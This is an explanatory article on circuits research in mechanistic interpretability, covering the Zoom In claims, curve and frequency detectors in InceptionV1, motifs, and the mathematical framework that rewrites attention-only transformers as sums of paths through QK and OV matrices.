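# Circuits in neural networks: from Zoom In to the mathematical framework for transformers and feature circuits

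## What a circuit is, and the models in which circuits are sought

A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out a recognisable piece of computation. It consists of some of the network's internal units and the weighted connections between them. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Reverse-engineering is necessary because nobody writes or documents the procedure a neural network follows. Engineers choose an architecture and training data, and an automatic process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good.

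Circuits research aims to explain how a neural network computes its answer. Older tools are narrower in scope. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected an output. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, can show that some piece of information is present at a given depth. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, that neither tool reveals how the network computes its answer.

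The programme began in 2018, when Chris Olah started trying to explain individual neurons in terms of their weights. It grew into the work of the Clarity team at OpenAI, where Gabriel Goh found the first recurring pattern and Nick Cammarata studied larger and deeper circuits. In March 2020 the group set out its ideas in *Distill*, an online journal for interactive articles. This opened the "Circuits thread", a series of short papers on one image classifier, published alongside invited criticism. *Distill* labelled the series "early stage exploratory research". It ran until April 2021. *Distill* suspended publication that July, with its volunteer editors citing burnout and doubts about the journal format (Distill, 2021). Olah had by then co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where, according to Fortune (2026), he leads interpretability research. In December 2021 his new team launched a successor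 on language models, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, on its own website because *Distill* was no longer an option. The thread's feed listed a new article as recently as July 2026.

### Neurons, weights and directions

A neuron in an artificial network is a small function. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that input. A positive weight means that the incoming number raises the sum, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. The commonest non-linear function in vision models is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a neuron with two inputs,

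activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Suppose that x₁ is 1 when a picture contains a wheel and 0 otherwise, and that x₂ does the same for car windows. Let both weights be 1 and the bias −1. A wheel alone gives max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, windows alone also give 0, and the two together give 1, so the neuron computes a logical AND. A reader can interpret the weights and bias this way only by knowing what the inputs represent, and much of circuits research consists of working that out.

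Networks arrange neurons in layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layer before. A layer's activations on one input form a list, or vector, and a direction is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for example, a photograph that produces the activations (3, 4) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A photograph that produces (5, 0) activates the first neuron more but has a value of only 3 along that direction. So a layer can represent a property that no single neuron in it represents. A single neuron is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1).

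A direction has weights to neurons in the next layer, just as a single neuron does. If a direction combines two neurons with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, and a neuron in the next layer has weights 1 and 2 from those neurons, its effective weight from the direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Researchers can therefore describe a circuit using directions when individual neurons are poorly suited to the task, for instance because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

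A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction of this kind. The architecture specifies the network's neurons but not its features, so a claim such as "this neuron detects curves" needs evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats neurons as coordinates and features as hypotheses about the variables that a model uses.

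### InceptionV1, an image classifier

The *Distill* thread concentrated on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). The network takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and scores it against 1,000 categories. It has 22 layers with weights, uses ReLU throughout, and was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. A group of seven such networks won the classification contest, with the right category missing from its five best guesses for 6.67 per cent of the test images. Around a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog, which helps explain why so many of the network's neurons respond to dogs.

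InceptionV1's main operation is the convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same function at each position. The grids mostly measure 1 by 1, 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, and each "Inception module" runs all three sizes side by side and joins their outputs. Circuits researchers count a detector and all its copies across the image as one neuron. The module named 3b, for example, outputs 480 detectors at 28 by 28 positions, which makes 376,320 activations but only 480 neurons. The whole model has around 10,000 neurons, which the *Distill* group considers few enough for a team to examine one by one.

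Convolution also makes the weights easier to read. A 5-by-5 convolution connects two neurons with 25 weights, one for each relative position. These weights form a small picture of where the earlier feature excites the later neuron and where it inhibits it.

### Transformer language models

A transformer language model receives text and predicts what comes next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. For example, a common scheme stores "Ralph" with a space before it as one token, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands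 in a large one.

After embedding the tokens, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers.

An attention layer moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head scores the current token and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and collects information from those positions in proportion to their shares. It then adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, in a sentence about Michael Jordan (adapted from Sawant and Krejčí), a head at the word "plays" can bring over information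 from "Jordan". Separate sets of weights determine where a head attends and what it carries across. Researchers call the first set the QK circuit, for "query" and "key". The second, the OV circuit, for "output" and "value", determines what the head copies and how that affects the output.

MLP layers process each position separately. They consist of ordinary neurons, and each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The non-linear function is often a smoother variant of ReLU. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

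After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final state of the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

The *Distill* methods did not carry over unchanged to transformers. MLP neurons resemble the neurons of a vision model, but an attention head has no counterpart in InceptionV1. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes it reasonable to examine neurons one at a time. No such function acts on the residual stream, so in principle one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and obtain exactly the same model. Its individual coordinates should then mean nothing in particular, although Anthropic reported in 2023 that trained models do favour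 some coordinates, and tentatively attributed this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Because of these difficulties, Elhage and colleagues started with models of at most two layers and no MLPs, far smaller than GPT-3, a large language model of the time with 96 layers.

The meaning of "circuit" changed as research moved from vision models to transformers. In the vision work, the nodes of a circuit are features. In work on transformers, the term typically refers to a path through heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour, according to the glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). Under this definition, researchers can identify the components responsible for a behaviour without determining what each one represents.

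### Three speculative claims

The essay that opened the *Distill* thread gave the programme its premises. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims:

- "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions.
- "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits."
- "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is the universality claim.

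"Zoom In" also claims that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. It presents its claims as deliberately speculative, partly as statements of fact and partly as advice on how to look at a network.

The model for this was Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. The first two, which biology kept, were that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. The third, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong, because cells come from the division of other cells. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim is worth stating clearly even when it may turn out to be wrong.

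Researchers disagreed about features at the time. Some thought the existence of meaningful neurons was almost too obvious to discuss. Others had evidence that image classifiers rely largely on texture, and suspected that apparent object detectors were being misread. Olah and colleagues noted that part of the problem was a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object. The two can respond similarly to most photographs while computing different things. Their confidence in meaningful features came from thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, including curve detectors, but they conceded that polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle.

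The circuits claim depends on the features claim, because interpreting a weight between two units requires knowing what the units represent. These circuits are often small, with fewer than a dozen features.

The group acknowledged that it had only anecdotal evidence for universality, but thought the programme could survive without it. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers might compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few models that are particularly important to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Sawant and Krejčí write that without universality the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. The group's view is more convincing, because a correct account of one widely used model would be worth having even if it applied to no other, though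 each new model would then take as much work to understand as the last.

### Interpretability as a natural science

*Zoom In* also proposed a standard of evidence. It likened interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, with no agreement on what to study, how to study it or how to judge results. Researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark for interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction preferred to test whether explanations help users. Both approaches measure usefulness, but an explanation can be useful without being true. Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, and making claims about it that an experiment could refute.

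Such claims are hard to make about a whole network but much easier to make about a small circuit. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For the invented neuron with inputs for wheels and windows, doubling the weight from the wheel input means that a wheel alone gives max(0, 2 − 1) = 1, so the neuron should begin to fire at bicycles. If it doesn't, the account of the circuit is wrong. A related test is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value such as zero, to see what changes. Ablating the window input of the original neuron should stop it from firing at cars.

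With three numbers, these predictions are simple arithmetic. In a real network, a neuron may have hundreds of inputs, and the researcher's account will mention the few with large weights and omit the rest. Editing the weights then tests whether the omitted inputs can be ignored.

The group expected critics to say that this kind of work is too qualitative to count as science, and replied that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. By the group's account, the microscope languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) were still using the biological framing in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

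This rigour limits the scope of the claims. A verified statement about a dozen features falls far short of establishing what a model will do, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about its circuits, but in 2020 they had not demonstrated this for any complete model.

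## Vision circuits: testing what a neuron detects and reading the weights

The *Distill* group built its most detailed case on ten neurons in module 3b of InceptionV1, whose output it calls layer mixed3b. Each neuron fires in response to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw, and because these neurons are only a few layers deep, the group could trace their connections back to the pixels.

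"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, separated four claims:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function. This needs evidence, because another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.
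- Family: the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed seven tests for claims about what a neuron detects. Four use feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic images and rotation to test what makes the neuron fire. The other three test the circuit by checking how earlier neurons build the feature, how later neurons use it, and whether handwritten weights can reproduce it.

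### What makes the neurons fire

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that one neuron fires more strongly. For each of the ten neurons, the result is a picture of a curve. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so the link between the curve and the neuron's firing is causal. Cammarata and colleagues also rewarded the process for producing images that differed from one another, and still got curves. This suggests that no other kind of stimulus excites the neuron about equally. The method could miss a stimulus that excites the neuron only weakly, because it searches for the strongest activation.

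Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can also mislead. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a classifier that tells photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization. The circuit passes on the activation of, for example, a feather unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut unit when it is synthetic. The visualization then shows doughnuts, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Nobody had manipulated the curve detectors in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process visualizations largely along different paths from natural images, so the picture that excites a neuron most may be a poor guide to how it responds to natural images.

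Dataset examples show how a neuron responds to real photographs. The *Distill* group focused on neuron 379 of the layer (3b:379), which fires in 11 per cent of cases across the dataset. The images that activate it most contain curves like the one in its visualization, while those that activate it weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly off-angle. Straight lines tend to leave its input sum near zero, and curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation produce the most negative sums. Cammarata also labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images or opposing curves, and the labels separated cleanly by activation.

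The result looked less tidy once the group accounted for how often each level of activation occurs. Strong activations are too rare to see on a plot of frequencies, and the neuron fires weakly or not at all on most of the images that count as curves. The group attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They preferred a measure that multiplies each activation by its frequency. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 on ninety images and 60 on two others, the two strong responses supply 120 of a total of 210, or 57 per cent of its output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the output of 3b:379.

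The group attributed the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, and had some evidence for this. Multiplying each activation in the previous module by its weight gives its exact contribution to the neuron's input sum. When the group visualized these contributions, they found faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. He had found such cases hard to judge because, after hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages. The pictures also help to rule out the idea that 3b:379 is a clock detector, a fair suspicion since many of its strongest examples are clocks. However, the group made the pictures by feature visualization, so this part of the case for purity shares some of that method's weaknesses.

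Photographs aren't labelled with radius or angle, so the group drew its own curves. Some simple drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and fill made little difference. Angles activated them less than arcs did, and the response grew as the group rounded off the corner. Straight edges produced a partial response in a narrow band of orientations, as one might expect if an edge is a curve with infinite radius.

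The drawings also exposed a weakness in the neurons, since barely perceptible changes in a curve could shift their activation by several standard deviations. The method is limited too, because synthetic images test only the shapes that someone thinks to draw.

To check that the ten neurons form a family, the group rotated photographs that excite one of them. As that neuron stops firing, the neuron with the next orientation starts. This makes it very unlikely that the ten are unrelated detectors that all happen to respond to curves. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in orientation and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more curve detectors in the gaps by using a sparse autoencoder to look for directions instead of neurons.

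Rotation shows that the neurons divide up a single variable, orientation, but leaves open whether each neuron is a natural unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, described InceptionV1's activations using small groups of directions instead of single ones. One group stayed active at every orientation, and its activity traced a closed loop as the curve turned through 360 degrees. Patterns that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 89 per cent of the group's variance. On this account, the ten neurons all read from one continuous representation of orientation. They still detect curves, but counting them as ten separate features would be a mistake, and the premise that a feature corresponds to a direction would fit the programme's best-studied example only loosely.

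### Reading the curve detector's weights

A small invented example shows how an algorithm can be legible in weights. A neuron looks at a 3 by 3 patch in which each cell is 1 if it contains part of a line and 0 if it is empty. Its weights are +1 on three cells that form an arc and −0.5 elsewhere:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Middle | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
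| Bottom | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An arc that fills the three positive cells scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A vertical line down the left column shares two cells with the arc and scores 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The arc rotated 180 degrees covers only negative cells and scores −1.5. A filled patch scores 3 − 3 = 0, so the negative weights keep the neuron from firing at any large blob. Of these four patterns, only the matching arc produces a positive activation after a bias of −1.5 and a ReLU.

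The curve detectors in 3b take their input mainly from line detectors and less sophisticated curve detectors in module 3a. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one in the same orientation. The positive weights in this grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. Early detectors whose small curves run tangent to the later neuron's preferred curve therefore excite it at each point along that curve, while early detectors in the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same path. For example, if each matching piece of curve adds 1 and each opposed piece subtracts 1, three matching pieces score 3, while two matching pieces and an opposed one score 1.

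When curve detectors in 3a and 3b prefer slightly different orientations, the positive weights between them are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two line up better. Detectors in 3a also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. The inhibition is consistent with the absence of these "echoes" in 3b.

Reading the weights tests how the feature is built. The main inputs to neuron 3b:379 are lines and curves. If it were a texture detector that merely correlated with curves, they should be textures. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, but they said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, so the test cannot exclude a minor second cause.

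The later neurons that rely on the curve detectors provide a separate check. They respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and they use the detectors as one would expect. A circle detector, for example, combines curve detectors of different orientations, each at the matching part of the ring. So the rest of the network uses a curve detector's output as information about curves, although it may also use it for other things. Curve detectors also respond weakly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the group called combing. *Curve Detectors* offers several explanations and favours none. Combing may arise because some curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the markings on a clock. It may be a by-product of a convenient way to build the detector, or it may help later neurons to detect fur, which would give the curve detectors a second function.

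For the seventh test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand. The handmade neurons approximate the natural ones on drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters but can be described briefly. Gabor filters combine into simple lines, which combine into better lines and early curves, which combine into full curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression in a transformer for images.

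This test is harder to pass than the others, because an explanation that leaves out an essential step will produce a network that doesn't work. But passing it shows only that the algorithm is sufficient for the behaviour the group compared. The handmade detectors lack the natural ones' robustness to colour and texture, so some of the weights the simple description leaves out must matter in real photographs.

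Olah and colleagues concluded from the seven tests only that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to its own range of angles, and that any other stimulus that excites them is rare or weak. This seems right about how the neurons behave, but the account of how the network produces that behaviour is less complete, because it depends on which weights one looks at.

### The weights that a diagram leaves out

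In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explained that their group generally left out the long tail of small weights because inspecting them all was impractical. They did not know how much these weights mattered, but suspected they could be important because some neurons have several meanings.

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justified the choice of connections in the group's diagrams, and measured how much of a neuron's behaviour survived the simplification. They worked with kernels, the grids of weights that each connect one neuron to another. For a chosen neuron, they scored every earlier kernel by its estimated effect on the activation, deleted the lowest-scoring ones without retraining, and compared the neuron's activations before and after on 2,000 photographs. One neuron in AlexNet, an older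 image classifier, had 12,864 kernels leading to it from all earlier layers, but a circuit of just 13 produced activations highly correlated with the originals.

That neuron was a favourable case. When Hamblin and colleagues tested all 896 neurons in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, some survived the removal of 99.9 per cent of their kernels and others degraded quickly. In a version of AlexNet they trained to rely on fewer connections, every neuron kept a correlation above 0.99 after losing half of its kernels. They also sampled 60 neurons at random from each of several networks, including an Inception model, and found that short lists of kernels typically approximate later features well. These results partly address the complaint that circuits researchers show only hand-picked examples. They also mean that researchers can ignore the tail for some neurons but not others, and have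 to measure to find out which.

Another problem is that many of InceptionV1's large convolutions come after a bottleneck, a 1 by 1 convolution that squeezes the previous layer into a small number of channels. The bottleneck's neurons often have several meanings, so the group skipped them. It multiplied the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it and treated the product, which it called an expanded weight, as a direct connection. The 5 by 5 grid of weights between curve detectors is one such product.

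Multiplying the weights ignores the ReLU between them. Suppose an early neuron has a weight of 2 to a bottleneck neuron, which has a weight of 3 to a late neuron. The expanded weight is 6. But if other inputs hold the bottleneck neuron's sum at −5, raising the early activation from 0 to 1 lifts this sum to −3. The ReLU outputs zero both times, and the late neuron receives nothing from it. An expanded weight describes what happens when the neurons in between are active, which they may not be on a given image.

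Studying neurons this closely is also laborious. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, and came to think that a complete investigation of its ten neurons would fill a book. The model has thousands more neurons. They answered that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance from feature visualizations and dataset examples, and that they had understood the basics of curve detectors this way from the start. This is reasonable for a first survey, but Geirhos and colleagues warn against relying on a glance at visualizations.

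*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) presents an automatic method for finding the connections that matter to a task in vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. Its circuits are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods, while preserving performance. Circuits for the same class of object, found from different samples of images, had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit, so two circuits of 80 connections each that share 60 score 60/100 = 0.6. *Seeing Through Circuits* suggests thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single true one. Automation makes the choice of connections less arbitrary, but someone still has to work out what the chosen parts represent.

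### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that the group had not predicted. This helps answer a possible objection to the work on curve detectors, which are easy to guess in advance, that researchers were finding what they expected to see. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors, respond when one side of a patch contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low frequency).

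The group put these neurons through similar tests. Visualizations always showed fine texture on only one side, even when the method rewarded varied images. In photographs, the neurons often fired where a sharp object stood against an out-of-focus background, such as at the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also fired at the text of a watermark and at the line between a music player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. They are not simply boundary detectors, because they respond to changes in frequency even where there is no object boundary. The group also tested them with artificial patterns, varying the direction of the change and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of directions, and the family together covered the full circle.

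The weights suggested that the network builds these directional detectors from parts with no direction, rather than from earlier neurons that already detect frequency changes in particular directions. The strongest inputs to every neuron in the family fell into the same two clusters, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse or smooth ones. The group then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns, and recovered a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. In tests on artificial textures, both factors responded to frequency as predicted, and their responses varied little with orientation. The high-frequency factor excites each detector on one side of its receptive field and inhibits it on the other, and the low-frequency factor does the reverse. At least one input, a texture-contrast neuron, did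 not fit neatly, because it has spatial structure of its own but contributes as if it were a plain high-frequency detector.

The main users of these neurons are boundary detectors in the next layer. Of the twenty neurons there with the largest overall weights from the family, eight take part in detecting boundaries of some kind. They usually respond in the same way whichever side has the fine detail, and this is a case where expanded weights give the wrong answer. In a simplified version, let L and R be the amount of fine detail on the left and right of a patch, and let a boundary detector add up two opposite high-low detectors:

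boundary = max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L).

Fine detail on the left only (L = 1, R = 0) gives 1 + 0 = 1, and fine detail on the right only gives 0 + 1 = 1. Multiplying out the weights drops the two ReLUs and leaves (L − R) + (R − L) = 0 for every image, so fine texture appears to have no effect on the boundary detector when it has a strong one. Voss and colleagues described this cancellation in a real boundary detector and suggested looking instead at the influence on particular images, or at the largest influence one neuron can have on the other.

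### Dog heads

The curve and frequency circuits lie in the early layers. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers. In three of those layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Neurons at the end respond to both pathways, so they detect a dog's head whichever way it faces.

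The positions of the weights fit this account. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. In the last step, the regions of excitation for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts converge on the same point.

The mutual inhibition helps prevent the network from responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. If l and r stand for the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, the simplified circuit computes max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l), the same expression as for the boundary detector. The output is 1 for one clear head and 0 when the evidence for both directions is equal. When l and r are both 1, a neuron that added them would output 2. The real circuit behaves this way only partly, because parts of the head also influence the later neurons by more direct routes.

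There is less evidence here than for curves. The group had visualizations, dataset examples and weights, and pointed out that a 3D model could produce dog heads at any angle. It also planned to test its account by editing the weights, but the thread ended without an article reporting that test.

### Motifs

Olah and colleagues used the term "motif" for a pattern that recurs across many circuits, borrowing it from systems biology, which studies such patterns in networks of genes or neurons. The dog-head circuit is an example of a motif they called "unioning over cases," in which the network detects several cases separately, then combines them in a neuron that responds to any of them. They also counted superposition as a motif, after finding that the network spread a car detector's signal across neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs.

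Equivariance, the motif in the curve family, means that transforming the input has the same effect as rearranging the neurons. This can be written f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is an image, f gives the activations, and g is a transformation such as a rotation. If an image produces the activations (9, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) in ten curve detectors with evenly spaced orientations, turning it by 36 degrees should produce (0, 9, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also reports equivariance for size, hue and mirror images. Mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, become common in the middle layers, where rotated copies are less prominent.

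The symmetry extends to the weights. The connection between two curve detectors depends mainly on the angle between their orientations, and the grid of weights rotates with the detectors. Ten early and ten late detectors are connected by 100 grids, but if the symmetry were exact, a researcher would need to understand only ten. High-low frequency detectors get their rotational symmetry from two factors that have no direction. Other circuits reverse this weight pattern. One, for instance, combines colour-contrast detectors of every orientation into a single neuron that detects a green centre with a purple surround.

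The group thought that motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run, because explaining a motif helps with every circuit in which it appears, while explaining one circuit covers only a few neurons. Given how long the curve detectors took, understanding even a single vision model by hand probably requires some shortcut of this kind. The group still wanted to understand a good number of individual circuits first.

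Real families are less regular than the definition. Some have missing members, and one neuron may have slightly different connections from the others, a difference that an explanation of the whole family would leave out. The equivariance article also acknowledges that its diagram of curve-to-curve weights uses four detectors chosen for their clean weights and even spacing.

The group tried a check that did not depend on choosing examples from InceptionV1. It trained a new, loosely similar network and forced half of its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies. If the group had identified rotational families correctly, the forced families should resemble the natural ones. The new network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but its layer corresponding to mixed3b learned rotated families of curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1.

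## Rewriting a transformer as a sum of paths

The *Distill* method starts with neurons that a researcher can interpret, then reads the weights between them. Elhage and colleagues found few such neurons in transformers and struggled to form hypotheses about what the MLP neurons did. The main exception was a group about 5 per cent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The residual stream was no easier to study directly. It has no neurons, and halfway through a 50-layer model, it connects 100 MLP neurons in earlier layers with 100 in later layers for each of its dimensions.

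This is why the group began with its small attention-only models, although it called the missing MLPs a major weakness. Most of these models had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and a stream of 768 dimensions. The equations also leave out biases and layer normalization, a rescaling step that transformers apply when a layer reads from the stream. Elhage and colleagues considered both omissions superficial. Biases are easy to restore by adding a dimension to the stream that always equals one.

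### The residual stream and virtual weights

In a model with one attention layer, the stream at the end is the embedding plus the output of each head:

x¹ = x⁰ + h₁(x⁰) + h₂(x⁰) + … + h₁₂(x⁰).

Each head reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Nothing happens to that vector afterwards except that other vectors join the sum. To find how strongly an early component affects the input of a later one, a researcher can multiply the early component's output matrix by the later one's input matrix:

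virtual weights = W_I (later) × W_O (earlier).

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and an early unit adds (1, 2) to it when active. A later unit reads the stream with weights (3, −1). The virtual weight between them is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, however many layers lie in between. If the early unit wrote (1, 3) instead, the virtual weight would be 3 − 3 = 0, and the later unit would receive nothing from it. Components can therefore share the stream without interfering, by writing to directions that others do not read. A 64-dimensional head has plenty of room to do this in a 768-dimensional stream. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by reading information and writing its negative.

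Virtual weights don't depend on the stream's coordinates, which are arbitrary. Rotating the two-dimensional stream by a quarter turn changes the written vector to (−2, 1) and the reading weights to (1, 3), but their product is still −2 + 3 = 1.

The blogger nostalgebraist had used the same additive structure a year earlier, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The post's method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. In the largest GPT-2 model, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and the guesses then converged on the final prediction, often well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for example, the early guess was "million". The lens shows a provisional guess but not which components produced it, and nostalgebraist warned that the stream may hold information that does not appear as a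 guess about the next token. Elhage and colleagues instead traced each term of the sum to the logits separately.

### Two matrices for each attention head

The usual description of an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one for each head, gives the same answer:

[W_O¹ W_O²] × [r¹; r²] = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r².

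So the heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs simply add up. Each head has four matrices of its own, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and computes its output at position i in four steps:

1. It forms a query from the stream at the current position, W_Q x_i, and a key at each position j up to and including i, W_K x_j.
2. It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j.
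3. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik). The full table of shares, A, is the attention pattern.
4. It forms a value at each position, W_V x_j, adds up the values in proportion to the shares, and multiplies the result by W_O.

The query and key matrices appear only as the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the other two only as W_OV = W_O W_V. One can therefore write the head's output without mentioning queries, keys or values, except inside the attention pattern:

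h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what information it moves and how it writes that information to the destination. Both are 768 by 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64 because it passes through the head's 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say that running a model this way would be horribly inefficient, but the function is the same and its structure is easier to see.

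### Expanding the product

A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix, the whole model is

T = W_U W_E.

This is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the logit of one token when another has just appeared. The model cannot look at earlier tokens, so the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". The product also appears in the expansion of every larger transformer, as the direct path from embedding to output. There it tends to supply the bigram statistics that other parts of the model miss.

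With one attention layer, the stream at position i holds the token's own embedding plus whatever each head has brought over. Let t_j be the token at position j, written as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the stream by W_U gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j,

where h runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues write this for all positions at once as

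T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).

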